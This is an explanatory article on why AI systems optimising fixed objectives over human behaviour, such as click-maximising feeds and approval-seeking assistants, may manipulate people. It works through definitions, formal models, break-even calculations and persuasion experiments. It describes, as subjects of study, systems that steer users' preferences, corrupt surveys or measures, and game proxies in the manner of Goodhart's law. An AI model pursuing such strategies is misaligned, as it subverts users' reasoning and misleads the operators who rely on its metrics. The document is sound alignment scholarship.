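# Optimising a fixed objective over human behaviour: why systems that steer people toward a set outcome tend to manipulate them

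## What the argument claims, and what counts as manipulation

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems do what people actually want. One argument in the field is that a system with a fixed objective that depends on human behaviour will tend to achieve it by changing people. A system's objective is the quantity that its designers built or trained it to maximise. For a news feed, that may be clicks, and for a chatbot, it may be users' approval. Either system can raise its score by serving people better or by making them more inclined to click or approve. According to the argument, the second way is often easier, so a capable system will tend to take it.

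Suppose a company sets the target "80% of customers report being satisfied" and gives an automated system control of its service, its advertising and its customer survey. The system can improve the service by shortening queues and replacing faulty goods. It can change the customers by lowering their expectations until the old service satisfies them. It can also corrupt the survey by sending it only to people who have just received a refund. Each of these brings the figure to 80%, and the figure does not show which one happened. The company wanted good service, but the target it set is a proxy, a measurable substitute for good service, and the system optimises the proxy.

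Four premises lead to the conclusion:

1. The score depends on people: what they do, say or feel enters into the objective.
2. The system's actions can change people in ways that affect the score.
3. For the same gain in score, changing people sometimes costs less than serving them.
4. The system finds the best-scoring route open to it and takes it.

If all four premises hold, the system will sometimes change people because doing so helps it meet its objective. The last premise depends on the objective being fixed, since a fixed objective gives the system no reason to stop when the people concerned would object, or to reconsider what its designers meant. Each premise can fail separately. The first is false for a rainfall forecaster, and the second is false for a system whose messages hardly influence anyone. The third requires comparing the resources that different options take, which can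 be done formally and may give different results for different products. The fourth is a matter of degree. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) lists reasons why a system might not use an effective way of influencing people: too little data, too little training, low capacity, or a training process that settles on a strategy that is better than similar ones but not the best overall.

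A system can arrive at one of these strategies without starting with a plan to influence people. Training changes its policy, the rule it uses to choose its next action from what it has seen. In reinforcement learning, the system tries actions and receives rewards, and behaviour that earned more reward becomes more frequent. Much of the debate has been about recommenders, which choose which items a person sees and in what order. Their operators commonly score them on engagement, which is recorded use of the product, such as clicks, replies, viewing time or return visits. Some recommenders learn by reinforcement, while others are trained only to predict the next click.

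### Bostrom's sponsor and Russell's news feed

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument an extreme form in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). In the extract published as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, a machine has the final goal "make the project's sponsor happy". While it is weak, it can please the sponsor only in roughly the intended ways, such as answering questions helpfully, behaving charmingly and making money. It gets better at all of these as its abilities grow. Eventually it works out that implanting electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would achieve the goal more fully and more reliably, and it does so. The early machine pleased the sponsor in acceptable ways partly because it lacked the means to do otherwise, so its behaviour was poor evidence of what a stronger machine would do.

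Bostrom calls such outcomes perverse instantiation. *Superintelligence 12*, a set of reading notes on the book, explains that the machine does what someone asked, but in an unforeseen and destructive way because that is the easiest way to satisfy the request. A second example shows how hard the fault is to patch. A machine told to make people smile paralyses their faces into smiles. When the programmers forbid direct interference with the facial muscles, the machine stimulates the part of the brain that controls those muscles, according to the retelling published by IEET, a technology-ethics institute. The smile was a proxy for happiness, and the machine corrupts that measurement, whereas the electrodes in the sponsor's brain change the feeling itself. Both stories are thought experiments about machines far more powerful than any that exist. They show what follows if the premises hold without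 limit, but give no evidence about how far the premises hold for a real product.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, applied the argument to real products. He criticises what he calls the standard model of AI, in which the machine pursues a fixed, known objective. In a 2022 essay, he predicts that this model will become untenable in real applications because people find it so difficult to specify objectives completely and correctly. His chapter *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* calls content selection on social media perhaps the clearest example of technology shaping humans when it should be the other way round.

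The best-known statement of the example is in Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019). Russell claims that an algorithm told to maximise clicks will score higher if it changes what people like, so that they become more predictable. Its designer expects it to show them what they already like. Suppose a reader clicks on three in ten political items, whichever side the items favour. No selection of political items will raise the feed's click rate above 30%. If months of selected items turn the reader into a partisan who clicks on six in ten items from one side, the feed can show only that side and double its click rate. Russell adds that people with more extreme views tend to be more predictable in what they click on, and he blames this process for effects including the resurgence of fascism.

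He repeated the claim in his 2021 Reith Lectures, an annual BBC radio series, saying that the algorithms had learned to maximise reward "by making the user more predictable" (quoted in the New Statesman, 2021). The claim combines several assertions, some stronger than others. It is almost a matter of arithmetic that a predictable reader produces more clicks, provided that what the reader predictably does is click. The other assertions are empirical: that extreme readers are more predictable, that feeds can push people to the extremes, and that the algorithms in use have learned to do so because it increases their reward. Researchers dispute the evidence for the last two.

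### Influence, persuasion, coercion and manipulation

The four premises are about change, not manipulation, and almost any interaction changes people. A news recommender that keeps a reader informed changes the reader's beliefs, which is influence in the neutral sense and usually welcome. Getting from "the system changes people" to "the system manipulates people" requires a definition of manipulation.

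In *Online Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) classify influence by how it affects a person's power to decide. Their running example is a car dealership manager who wants her sales staff to work longer hours. She persuades them if she argues that shoppers stay out later in summer, so late shifts would earn them more commission. Offering overtime pay is also persuasion, because the staff can weigh the offer and refuse it. If she threatens their jobs, she coerces them by leaving only one acceptable option. Coercion takes away choice but leaves judgement intact, because an employee has to understand a threat to give in to it.

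Manipulation interferes with the judgement itself. Susser and colleagues imagine someone who loves martinis and plans to spend the evening drinking, but agrees that this is a bad idea and worries about gaining weight. Friends who know all this share articles on the calories in alcohol where the drinker is likely to see them. The drinker reads them and stays sober, without knowing about the plan. On this account, the friends have manipulated the drinker because their influence was hidden, even though everything in the articles may be true and the decision is a better one. Deception, which means causing false beliefs, is only one way to manipulate someone. The manager would be deceiving people if she threatened to fire them without having the authority to do so.

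Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence on another person's decision-making. Manipulators usually exploit a weakness, and targeting a particular person's weaknesses makes the manipulation worse, but the only necessary condition the definition sets for the influence itself is that it is hidden. Several philosophers disagree with this condition. Anne Barnhill points to blatant guilt trips, and Moti Gorin to an employee who openly tempts a colleague, a recovering alcoholic, to relapse so that he can beat her to a promotion. Susser and colleagues reply that a target who knows about the influence either cannot resist it, and so is coerced, or can resist it and has merely acted on bad reasons. This reply keeps the boundary of manipulation clear, but it has to class a guilt trip as either a threat or a poor argument, and a guilt trip seems to be neither.

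The disagreement matters for commercial systems because many of them exploit people's weaknesses openly. Susser and colleagues judge that Uber manipulated its drivers with maps that mixed current demand with predicted demand. They do not call it manipulation when Uber queues a driver's next ride before the current one ends, because the driver can see what is happening. By the same reasoning, a feed that openly exploits boredom might not be manipulative. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) accepts covertness as a good proxy for manipulation but warns against tying the two too closely. A broader definition, influence that works by bypassing or exploiting a person's judgement, covers both hidden and open cases.

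Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, use a definition close to this broader one. They define manipulation as circumventing or weakening a person's capacity to reason, by exploiting mental shortcuts or misrepresenting information. They use "persuasion" for every attempt to change belief or behaviour, with manipulation as a harmful subset, whereas Susser and colleagues reserve "persuasion" for open appeals to a person's own judgement.

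### Four dimensions: incentive, covertness, harm and intent

Carroll and colleagues ask when an AI system manipulates people without any of its designers intending it to, which is a narrower question than the philosophers ask. They find four notions in existing definitions of manipulation and don't defend any single combination of them.

A system has an incentive to influence people when doing so raises the reward it receives in training. Carroll and colleagues trace incentives with diagrams of cause and effect. If a path runs from the system's action, through the user's state of mind, to the reward, the system has an incentive to control that state of mind. The first three premises describe this situation. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) defines a stricter version, the influence incentive, which exists when every best-scoring policy makes people's wants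 change differently from how they would have changed had the system done nothing (the inaction baseline). A system may never act on an incentive, so the incentive alone is not manipulation. Machines can also manipulate without having a target about people. For example, a language model can pick up manipulative habits by imitating the novels and internet posts in its training data.

Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Recent definitions still rely on it. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covert steering toward an objective hidden from the user, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes influence without the person's "full awareness or understanding". It is difficult to settle what the person must be unaware of. Someone may know that an algorithm arranges the feed but not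 what it maximises, or know the objective but not notice its effect on them. Asking people does not settle it, since they may be mistaken about the system, and the question itself can prompt them to agree.

Judging whether a system has harmed someone requires a baseline. The person's state before they used the system does not work, because people change anyway and many changes do them good. How they would have changed without the system is a better baseline, but for a recommender someone must decide whether "without" means a chronological feed, a competitor's feed or no platform at all. Some researchers avoid the problem by calling all intentional influence manipulative. Carroll and colleagues object that this would count software that orders mathematics exercises to help pupils learn faster as manipulative, because its purpose is to change what pupils believe.

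Akbulut and colleagues distinguish process harm from outcome harm. Process harm lies in the attempt to subvert someone's reasoning, and in their view manipulation always involves it. Outcome harm occurs only if the attempt succeeds and the resulting belief or action is bad for the person. In nine studies with 10,101 participants, they found that how often Google's Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues did not consistently predict how much people's beliefs and behaviour changed. A rule against manipulative methods and a rule against harmful results could therefore catch different systems. The European Union's AI Act is the second kind of rule, because it bans manipulative techniques only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm.

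Intent is the hardest of the four to apply to a machine. Susser and colleagues require it because, they argue, influences hidden by nature or accident would probably not undermine anyone's sense of having made their own decision, whereas people do not expect deliberate meddling. If they are right, a recommender with no intentions cannot manipulate anyone, and any manipulator must be a person or company behind it.

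A case from Carroll and colleagues challenges this view. A recommender that maximises engagement may lead viewers into a long video series, where the sunk cost fallacy, the tendency to continue something because one has already put time into it, keeps them watching after they lose interest. This can happen without anyone at the company choosing it and without the system having any concept of a sunk cost, because training favours sequences that keep people watching. The influence still differs from an accident because it persists by exploiting a human weakness. If viewers lost that weakness, further training would favour some other method.

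Carroll and colleagues propose a definition of intent that makes no claim about whether a system has a mind. A system intends a behaviour if we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective. They review ways to test for this. In work on defining intent for algorithms, Hal Ashton requires that the system had alternatives, could observe the result, foresaw that its action would cause it, and benefited from it. Foresight is difficult to establish in a language model because nobody can easily inspect its model of the world. Zachary Kenton and colleagues suggest changing how a system's actions affect the world and watching whether its behaviour adapts. If it adapts in ways that maintain its influence over a person, it appears to be planning. The video recommender might well fail Ashton's foresight requirement but pass the adaptation test, at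 least if retraining counts as part of the system.

Carroll and colleagues think that dropping intent altogether would also make the definition too lax. It would count as manipulation a single case in which a system, trying random actions in order to learn, happened to influence someone covertly and harmfully. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), which deals with social robots, does accept manipulation without intent, and describes a form that emerges as the robot models its user and interacts with them. The philosopher Marcia Baron takes a position in between. She argues that people can manipulate others without knowing it, if they have an aim and are reckless about the means. That description fits a company that sets an engagement target and never asks how its recommender meets it. Carroll and colleagues insist that talking about a system's intent does not absolve its designers.

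## When changing a person pays better than serving them

Whether a system scores higher by changing people than by serving them depends on how easily they change and how long the change keeps raising the score. A planner is a system that chooses each action for its effect on its total future score. It treats a person as part of its environment, as a program that runs a farm treats soil. The farm program will leave a field fallow for a year if later harvests more than make up for the lost one. Similarly, a planner scored on clicks will accept fewer clicks now if that turns the reader into someone who clicks more later. The reader's opinion of the plan affects the planner's choice only if it affects the clicks.

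### A break-even calculation

Suppose a news feed shows a reader one item at a time and scores a point for each click. If it serves the reader's present tastes, it gets 0.10 clicks per item. Alternatively, it can use 20 items to shift those tastes. The reader dislikes most of these items, and the feed gets only 0.02 clicks per item while it shows them. After the shift, it gets 0.15 clicks per item.

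Let H be the horizon, the number of items that count toward the score. Serving the reader earns 0.10H. Shifting the reader's tastes earns 20 × 0.02 = 0.4 clicks during the shift and 0.15 for each of the remaining H − 20 items, so it wins when

0.4 + 0.15(H − 20) > 0.10H,

which simplifies to H > 52. At exactly 52 items, both strategies earn 5.2 clicks. Over 100 items, shifting earns 12.4 clicks against 10 for serving, and over 1,000 items it earns 147.4 against 100.

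The shift loses 0.08 clicks on each of 20 items, or 1.6 clicks in total, and then gains 0.05 clicks per item. Recovering the loss takes another 32 items, so the feed breaks even after 52. In general, to find the number of items needed to break even, divide the clicks lost during the shift by the extra clicks per item afterwards, then add the length of the shift. If a feed will show someone thousands of items, a long shift that loses many clicks can still increase the total, even if the permanent gain per item is small.

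### A decision process in which the person can change

Computer scientists usually describe a planner's problem as a Markov decision process. This is a model with a set of states, a set of actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function that scores every step. The reward function never changes. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* drops that restriction and defines a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP, with five parts:

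- S, the possible states of the outside world.
- Θ, the possible cognitive states of the person. A cognitive state θ includes whatever affects the person's evaluations, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions.
- A, the actions open to the system.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that action a moves the world from s to s′ and the person from θ to θ′.
- R_θ(s, a, s′), the reward that a person in cognitive state θ would give to that step.

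Under the rule T, the system's actions can change the person, and under the family of reward functions, the changed person can score the same event differently. Someone must then decide which version of the person scores each step. In a recommender that learns from clicks by reinforcement, the current version does so by default, because each click comes from the person as they are at that moment. The system therefore maximises the sum of R_θt(s_t, a_t, s_t+1) over all steps t, where θt is the person's cognitive state at step t. The paper calls this objective real-time reward and compares it with seven others.

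In the paper's main example, Bob is in either a natural state or an influenced one. At each step, the system either shows him conspiracy theories, which puts him in the influenced state, or does nothing, which returns him to the natural state. In his natural state, Bob gives 10 points for being left alone and −100 for conspiracy content. In the influenced state, he gives −100 for being left alone and 100 for conspiracy content.

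Bob starts in the natural state. If the system leaves him alone for H steps, it scores 10H. If it shows him conspiracies at every step, the first exposure scores −100 and each later one scores +100, for a total of 100H − 200. Over two steps, the totals are 20 for leaving him alone and 0 for influencing him. Over three, they are 30 and 100. Influencing him continues to score higher over longer periods, even though he would revert if left alone, because the exposures that keep him influenced are also what he now rewards.

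One objection is that the penalty is too small. If becoming a conspiracy theorist is truly bad for Bob, his natural self should give it a penalty that grows with the horizon, until influencing him no longer raises the total score. The paper's answer is that this amounts to strategic voting. Natural Bob would be setting his score to defeat influenced Bob, who could respond by raising his own, and so on without end. In any case, Bob can't set such a penalty in a feed scored on clicks. However much he would object to how the feed is changing him, the most he can do to affect the score when he dislikes an item is not click on it.

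Influence can also be the best policy when both versions of the person would rather be left alone. In another of the paper's examples, the unchanged person gives 5 points for inaction and 0 for the influencing action, while the changed person gives 25 and 20. Both prefer inaction by 5 points. Over ten steps, leaving the person alone earns 50. Influencing them on the first nine steps and doing nothing on the last earns 0 + 8 × 20 + 25 = 185. The system gains by changing the person because the changed person scores both actions higher, much as a company can raise its satisfaction figure by lowering its customers' expectations.

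The mathematics can't determine whether a change is bad, so anyone who wants to treat two cases with the same numbers differently needs a reason from outside the model. The paper gives Bob's exact numbers to Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she dislikes until she feels energised and then appreciates. The best policy is again to influence her at every step, but many people would object less to the trainer than to the conspiracy feed.

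### Influence relative to doing nothing

The DR-MDP defines the inaction baseline as the probability of each possible sequence of the person's cognitive states under a policy that always does nothing. A policy influences the person if it changes those probabilities, and an influence incentive exists if every best policy does so. With no action, Bob stays in his natural state throughout, so real-time reward creates an influence incentive for any horizon of three steps or more.

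The definition compares whole sequences, so it covers more than conversion. A system also influences someone if it only speeds up a change that was coming anyway, or if it prevents one. For example, if Bob starts out influenced but would have lost interest in conspiracies, a system can prevent that change by continually feeding them to him.

The definition also counts side effects. Suppose a system's objective rewards only random behaviour, and random behaviour happens to change the people around it. Every best policy then changes them, so the system has an influence incentive under this definition even though its score does not depend on people. Tom Everitt and colleagues use a narrower test of whether the system could score differently if it could also set the person's state directly. This test is closer to the argument about manipulation, in which changing people is a means to a higher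 score, but it misses harmful side effects that the broader definition includes.

A real feed always shows something, so the modeller has to choose a baseline to count as inaction. In a clickbait example, the paper uses ordinary news, because a feed ranked by upvotes would show it by default, and calls the choice somewhat arbitrary. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) measures the distance between a person's expected preferences under the system and under a reference policy, and notes that the right reference depends on cultural and developmental context.

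### Theorem 1: why a long horizon favours influence

Bob's case depends on particular numbers. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* also proves a general result, Theorem 1, under these assumptions:

- There are finitely many states and actions, and every action has a certain outcome.
- The person has two possible reward functions, one before the change and one after it.
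- The system can reach a state in which a particular action changes the person, and the change is irreversible.
- Some policy earns a higher long-run average reward per step after the change than any policy can earn without it.

Under these assumptions, real-time reward creates an influence incentive whenever the horizon is long enough. The theorem does not cover Bob, because he reverts when left alone. His case still has an influence incentive, so the theorem's condition is sufficient but not necessary.

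The proof generalises the break-even calculation. It compares a policy that leaves the person alone with one that takes the shortest route to the point where it can change them, makes the change, and then follows the higher-reward policy. The second policy may fall behind by a fixed amount, C, before the change, but afterwards it gains an average of g per step (0.05 clicks in the feed example). After H steps its lead is roughly gH − C, which eventually becomes positive because gH grows without limit.

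The assumptions rule out anything that could interrupt this growth. The change is irreversible, so the system never has to make it again. Outcomes are certain, so an attempt to change the person always works. There are finitely many states, so any fixed way of acting eventually settles into a cycle. Its long-run average is therefore well defined, and the steps before the cycle do not affect it.

### Systems that need a person's agreement

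One apparent safeguard is to let the system pursue a goal only if the person agrees to it. In *Optimisation in manipulating humans*, AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong considers a system told to satisfy human preferences, in a world where drugs, brain surgery or extreme propaganda could give a person almost any values. He argues that this instruction usually goes wrong by coming to mean "maximise u if the human agrees to maximise u", for every goal u on some list. The system then scores best if the person agrees to whichever goal is easiest to achieve.

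For example, suppose an assistant can earn 2 points by helping someone write a novel or 9 by keeping their flat tidy, but only for the goal the person endorses. If it can't influence the person's wishes, it helps with whichever goal they choose. If it can, turning a would-be novelist into someone who cares only about a tidy flat earns it 7 more points, which is a net gain if making the change uses up fewer than 7 points. Armstrong's term for a person remade to hold one particular set of values is "engineered fanatic". *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) similarly describes an incentive for recommenders to shift users' preferences toward states that are easier to satisfy.

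Armstrong hoped to use this behaviour to detect manipulation. The units in which a goal is scored are arbitrary, so a designer can multiply all the novel's points by ten. An assistant that cannot influence the person will behave as before, because it still does its best at the chosen goal. An assistant that can influence them can now earn 20 points from the novel and 9 from the flat, so it will try to steer them toward the novel. If the person's final values depend on the choice of units, the system is probably shaping those values.

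Armstrong concedes that his test fails if the system can produce a yes-man, someone who agrees to anything it suggests. A yes-man is useful however the goals are scaled, because the system can propose whichever goal currently scores best. The designer could rescale the goals repeatedly and see the same kind of person each time, so the test would not reveal a problem. Making a yes-man can also be more useful to the system than making a fanatic, because it changes the person once and benefits every time it has something new to propose.

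### How much it costs to change someone

Experiments on persuasion suggest that AI systems have a more modest influence over people than the almost unlimited power Armstrong assumes. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, compared chatbots with the kind of videos political campaigns use, in two survey experiments with 10,417 participants. In the first, people either discussed immigration policy with a chatbot, watched a teacher argue for the same policy in a three-minute video, or watched an unrelated video. The researchers instructed the chatbot to be persuasive, drawing on training materials from earlier research on persuasive conversations.

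On a five-point scale, the chatbot raised support by 0.363 points compared with the unrelated video, and 0.206 points of that remained five weeks later. The teacher's video did about as well, at 0.349 and 0.196 points. A second experiment used a newer model, three political issues and campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds, and again the chatbot had no advantage. The chatbots ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, models from 2024 and early 2025, and the researchers warn that the results may not hold for more capable systems. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, cites a large study in which a single AI-written message moved policy attitudes by about 6 percentage points.

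These effects are real, but they are much smaller than Bob's conversion, and they fade. Chen and colleagues also estimated that chatbot persuasion costs $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, including the cost of getting people to take part, compared with $100 for ordinary campaign methods. The main obstacle to doing this on a large scale was finding enough people willing to talk to a political chatbot.

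This evidence is incomplete as a cost comparison because it covers the cost of changing a voter but not the cost of serving one, which for a campaign might mean adopting a policy the voter already supports. It also includes the cost of getting people's attention, which many of the systems in question do not have to pay. A popular feed or assistant already has that attention and can return to the same person every day. On the other hand, changing an opinion about tuition fees in one conversation is a different task from changing what someone enjoys reading, and success at one is little evidence about the cost of the other.

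*Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) offers a way to measure how far a platform can change its users' behaviour. A firm's performative power is the largest average change that any action open to it would cause in its users' data, such as the hours each viewer spends on a certain kind of video. *Performative Prediction* (2023) gives the example of a traffic service whose published predictions alter the routes drivers take.

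Hardt and colleagues use performative power to separate learning from steering. A firm that only learns fits its predictions to people as they are, while one that steers also considers how its predictions will change people. A steering firm may choose a less accurate model of today's users because using that model makes users easier to predict. The researchers prove that performative power limits how much a firm can gain by steering, provided that small changes in the data cause only small changes in its prediction error. Under that condition, a firm that cannot change people much can do little better than serve them as they are.

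In their model, a monopoly that can tailor its decisions to each user has the most power to steer them. Competition and alternatives to the service reduce that power, and two firms offering perfect substitutes can be enough to eliminate it. However, the model assumes that users respond rationally and adapt to a firm only while the service is worth the effort. Someone with a compulsive habit may not leave when a better service appears, so competition might protect people less against addictive content, which the same researchers mention as one way to steer.

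Performative power also concerns actions at a single point in time. A platform with little power on any one day might still change people considerably over a year, if small effects accumulate. A large value does not prove that anyone's tastes have changed, either. The researchers propose to estimate a lower limit on performative power from how much an item's position on the screen affects what people consume, but people may click on the top item because it is at the top, without any change in what they want.

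### When influence does not pay

Small changes to the feed example can delay the break-even point or remove it. Each row below changes one assumption and keeps the other illustrative numbers.

| Change to the example | Items needed to break even |
|---|---|
| None | 52 |
| Better selection raises clicks from serving to 0.13 per item | 130 |
| Better selection raises clicks from serving to 0.15 per item | Never |
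| The shift works on only one reader in ten | 340 |
| One reader in five leaves at the end of the shift | 100 |
| One reader in three leaves at the end of the shift | Never |
| The extra clicks shrink by 5% with every item | Never |

Improving the service weakens the incentive to change readers, because the feed loses more clicks while it shifts them and gains fewer afterwards. This assumes that better selection does not also raise the click rate of changed readers. If it did, the incentive could remain.

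The table's break-even point of 340 items applies when the feed treats every reader alike, including the nine in ten it cannot change. If the feed can recognise the susceptible readers in advance, it can shift only them and break even on each after 52 items. A planner can therefore have reason to target some people even in a population that is hard to influence on average.

A longer horizon does not necessarily favour influencing people when the benefits wear off. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* constructs a case in which leaving someone alone earns 1 point per step. Influencing them loses 10 points on each of the first two steps, then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, eventually falling below zero. Influence earns more in total over horizons of 6 to 15 steps, but less over 16 or more. Lost trust can have a similar effect. In the paper's clickbait example, misleading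 headlines bring in more reward at first, but users become disillusioned and reward the feed less from then on. Theorem 1 does not apply to such cases because the average reward after the change is no higher in the long run.

### The best policy and the policy that training finds

Even where Theorem 1 applies, "sufficiently long" may be very long. If shifting a reader's tastes raised the click rate from 0.10 to 0.101, recovering the 1.6 lost clicks would take 1,600 items. If the shift also took a thousand items instead of twenty, the feed would need about 81,000 items to break even. The theorem gives no estimate of these quantities for any product, and it assumes that a more rewarding state of the person exists.

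It also describes the best policy without showing that training will find it. The DR-MDP examples assume that the planner already knows how people change, whereas a real system has to learn this from data. That would be hard in the feed example, because the feed gets no extra clicks until it has shown 20 unpopular items in a row. If it chose at random between popular and unpopular items, only about one reader in a million would see unpopular items for all of the first 20. A large platform has enough readers for this to happen, but the system would still have to connect the later clicks with items it showed long before. Learning is much easier if each item shifts the reader a little and the click rate rises along the way, because the system can then improve step by step through trial and error.

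According to the paper, most recommenders in the research literature that learn by reinforcement train on stored records of user behaviour, or on users simulated from such records, rather than experimenting on live users. Some of those records may come from users who changed on their own, and a system could learn from them that a certain sequence of items precedes more clicking. It could also learn something false if the items did not cause the change or the simulation misrepresents how people respond. The paper leaves open whether recommenders now in use discover harmful long-term strategies of this kind.

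## The gap between what is measured and what people want

The news feed in the break-even calculation scored a point for each click, but a company that runs such a feed wants readers who keep coming back, and who are perhaps glad they did. It settles for clicks because a ranking program has to pick one item out of thousands and, as the review *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* points out, a goal like keeping users entertained gives the program no way to choose between them. A click arrives within seconds, is easy to record and belongs to a particular item.

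Companies usually use several levels of proxies. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which draws on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, describes four. At the lowest level, the ranking formula adds up predictions, such as the probability that a user will click on an item. At the second, the company decides whether to launch a change by comparing clicks and views in an experiment lasting one or two weeks. At the third, it judges a team over six to twelve months by comparing users who received the team's changes with a group that did not. At the highest, the goals for the whole company are figures such as revenue and the number of daily users. Each level is a proxy for the one above it, and even the highest does not measure whether users are better off.

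### Goodhart's law

In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes", which became known as Goodhart's law. If a feed shows articles at random, the ones people click on may well be better than the rest. Once a ranker searches millions of articles for those likely to get the most clicks, it also finds articles that attract clicks for reasons other than quality.

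David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguish four ways in which this happens, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) both summarise:

- Regressional: the proxy and the goal are imperfectly correlated, so the items with the highest scores owe part of them to something else. A basketball team that drafts players on height alone has this problem.
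- Extremal: the proxy tracks the goal over the usual range, but optimisation pushes it into a range where the relationship is different.
- Causal: the proxy and the goal go together without one causing the other, so raising the proxy does nothing for the goal.
- Adversarial: someone games the proxy.

Cunningham and colleagues report examples from Facebook that resemble two of these. An internal analysis found that users were less likely to call posts "good for the world", and more likely to call them "bad for the world", when the posts had very high reach, especially in the top one or two percent. This looks like the extremal variant. The adversarial variant appears in a 2019 analysis, which found that people outside the United States, mainly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran many of the most popular pages and groups for African Americans, Christians and Native Americans. Their main tactic was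 to repost copied content that had already attracted high engagement.

The regressional and extremal variants can occur without any change in readers, because they concern which items the ranker selects. A feed that makes its readers more inclined to click raises the proxy without offering better articles, so its failure is causal. The failure becomes adversarial if the system's own policy manipulates the proxy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) studied language models trained against a learned measure of answer quality, and judged them too weak to manipulate that measure. It warned that more capable systems might do so, and that its results could then stop holding.

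The damage from over-optimisation depends on how far the proxy can be wrong. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that which form occurs depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how often the proxy is wrong by a very large amount. If the errors are small, the top-scoring items are still reasonably good, but if a few items score far more than they deserve, a thorough search for high scores will find them.

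### Objectives that leave out something people value

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a result about incomplete objectives. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and is better off with more of any of them. Resources are limited, so these attributes can't all increase indefinitely. The system has a fixed objective that covers only some of them, and it maximises its score on that objective.

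One example is a recommender with four attributes, which are advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content, and the well-being of the community. Overall utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four values can add up to at most 100, which represents users' limited attention. The designers score the system only on revenue and engagement quality, because well-being is extremely hard to measure.

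Suppose the feed starts with 1 each for revenue and engagement quality and 7 each for diversity and well-being, and that none of these can fall below zero. Overall utility is 16. As the system moves attention toward the two measured attributes, utility rises to a maximum of 20, when all four stand at 5. The score is only 10 at that point, so the system continues. Its score peaks at about 14.1, when diversity and well-being have both fallen to zero. Overall utility is then also about 14.1, less than at the start.

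Theorem 1 in the paper shows more generally that if the system settles in a final state, every attribute its objective omits is at its minimum. Otherwise the system could score higher by lowering an omitted attribute a little further and using the freed resources to raise a measured one.

An omitted attribute's minimum may still be tolerable, but Theorem 2 gives two conditions under which the loss has no limit. First, any sufficiently large change to the world, in any direction, must be either impossible or bad for the person. (Formally, the set of feasible states above any given level of utility must be compact.) Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Then, for any level of utility, however low, optimisation eventually takes the person below it if that attribute's minimum is low enough. The first condition holds, for example, if attributes contribute separately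 to utility and to resource use, each increase uses at least some minimum amount of resources, and the benefit of a further increase shrinks toward zero relative to the resources it uses.

The theorem holds for any optimisation method, but only if the proxy is fixed and the system optimises it completely. Companies change their metrics and seldom optimise one completely. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that each step the system takes can improve people's situation if the system wastes no resources, people keep updating the proxy to cover whatever they currently value most, and the system does not change the world faster than they can respond.

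The model does not explicitly include manipulation, but a person's ability to form their own wants could be one of the omitted attributes. An objective based on clicks leaves out this ability, so a system that could gain clicks by reducing it would do so. The theorem does not establish whether a system can do this, which is the question discussed in the previous section.

### A user with two sets of preferences

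Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that a person has one consistent set of preferences. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) drop this assumption in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*. They compare a platform to a well-meaning party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of crisps. The host concludes that the guest loves crisps and refills the bowl, but the guest was hoping that someone would take it away. The platform in their model has no commercial motive and wants its users to be happy, but it treats a long session as a sign of happiness.

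Each user in the model has an impulsive self and a considered self, which the researchers call system 1 and system 2. Four numbers describe a session:

- v, the average value of an item to the considered self while it is still interested.
- W, the value of spending the same time on something else.
- q, the probability after each item that the considered self is still interested.
- p, the "moreishness" of the content, which is the probability that an item leads the impulsive self straight on to the next one.

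While the considered self is interested, the user gains v − W per item, for an average of 1/(1 − q) items. After that, the considered self would like to leave, but it gets the chance only when an item fails to hook the impulsive self. The user therefore watches another p/(1 − p) items on average, which are worth nothing to the considered self and cost W each. Adding the two stages gives:

value of the session = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

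length of the session = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

The considered self also decides whether to open the app. It foresees all this, and stays away if the value would be negative.

Take W = 1, v = 1.5 and q = 0.9. The considered self is then interested in 10 items on average and gains 0.5 from each. Suppose the platform makes its content more moreish and changes nothing else.

| Moreishness (p) | Items per session | Value to the user |
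|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 1/2 | 11 | 4 |
| 4/5 | 14 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 15 | 0 |
| 9/10 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

A platform that measures only session length sees sessions grow steadily from 10 items to 15, and then the user quits without warning. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when content varies only in moreishness, the content that produces the longest sessions has exactly zero value to the user.

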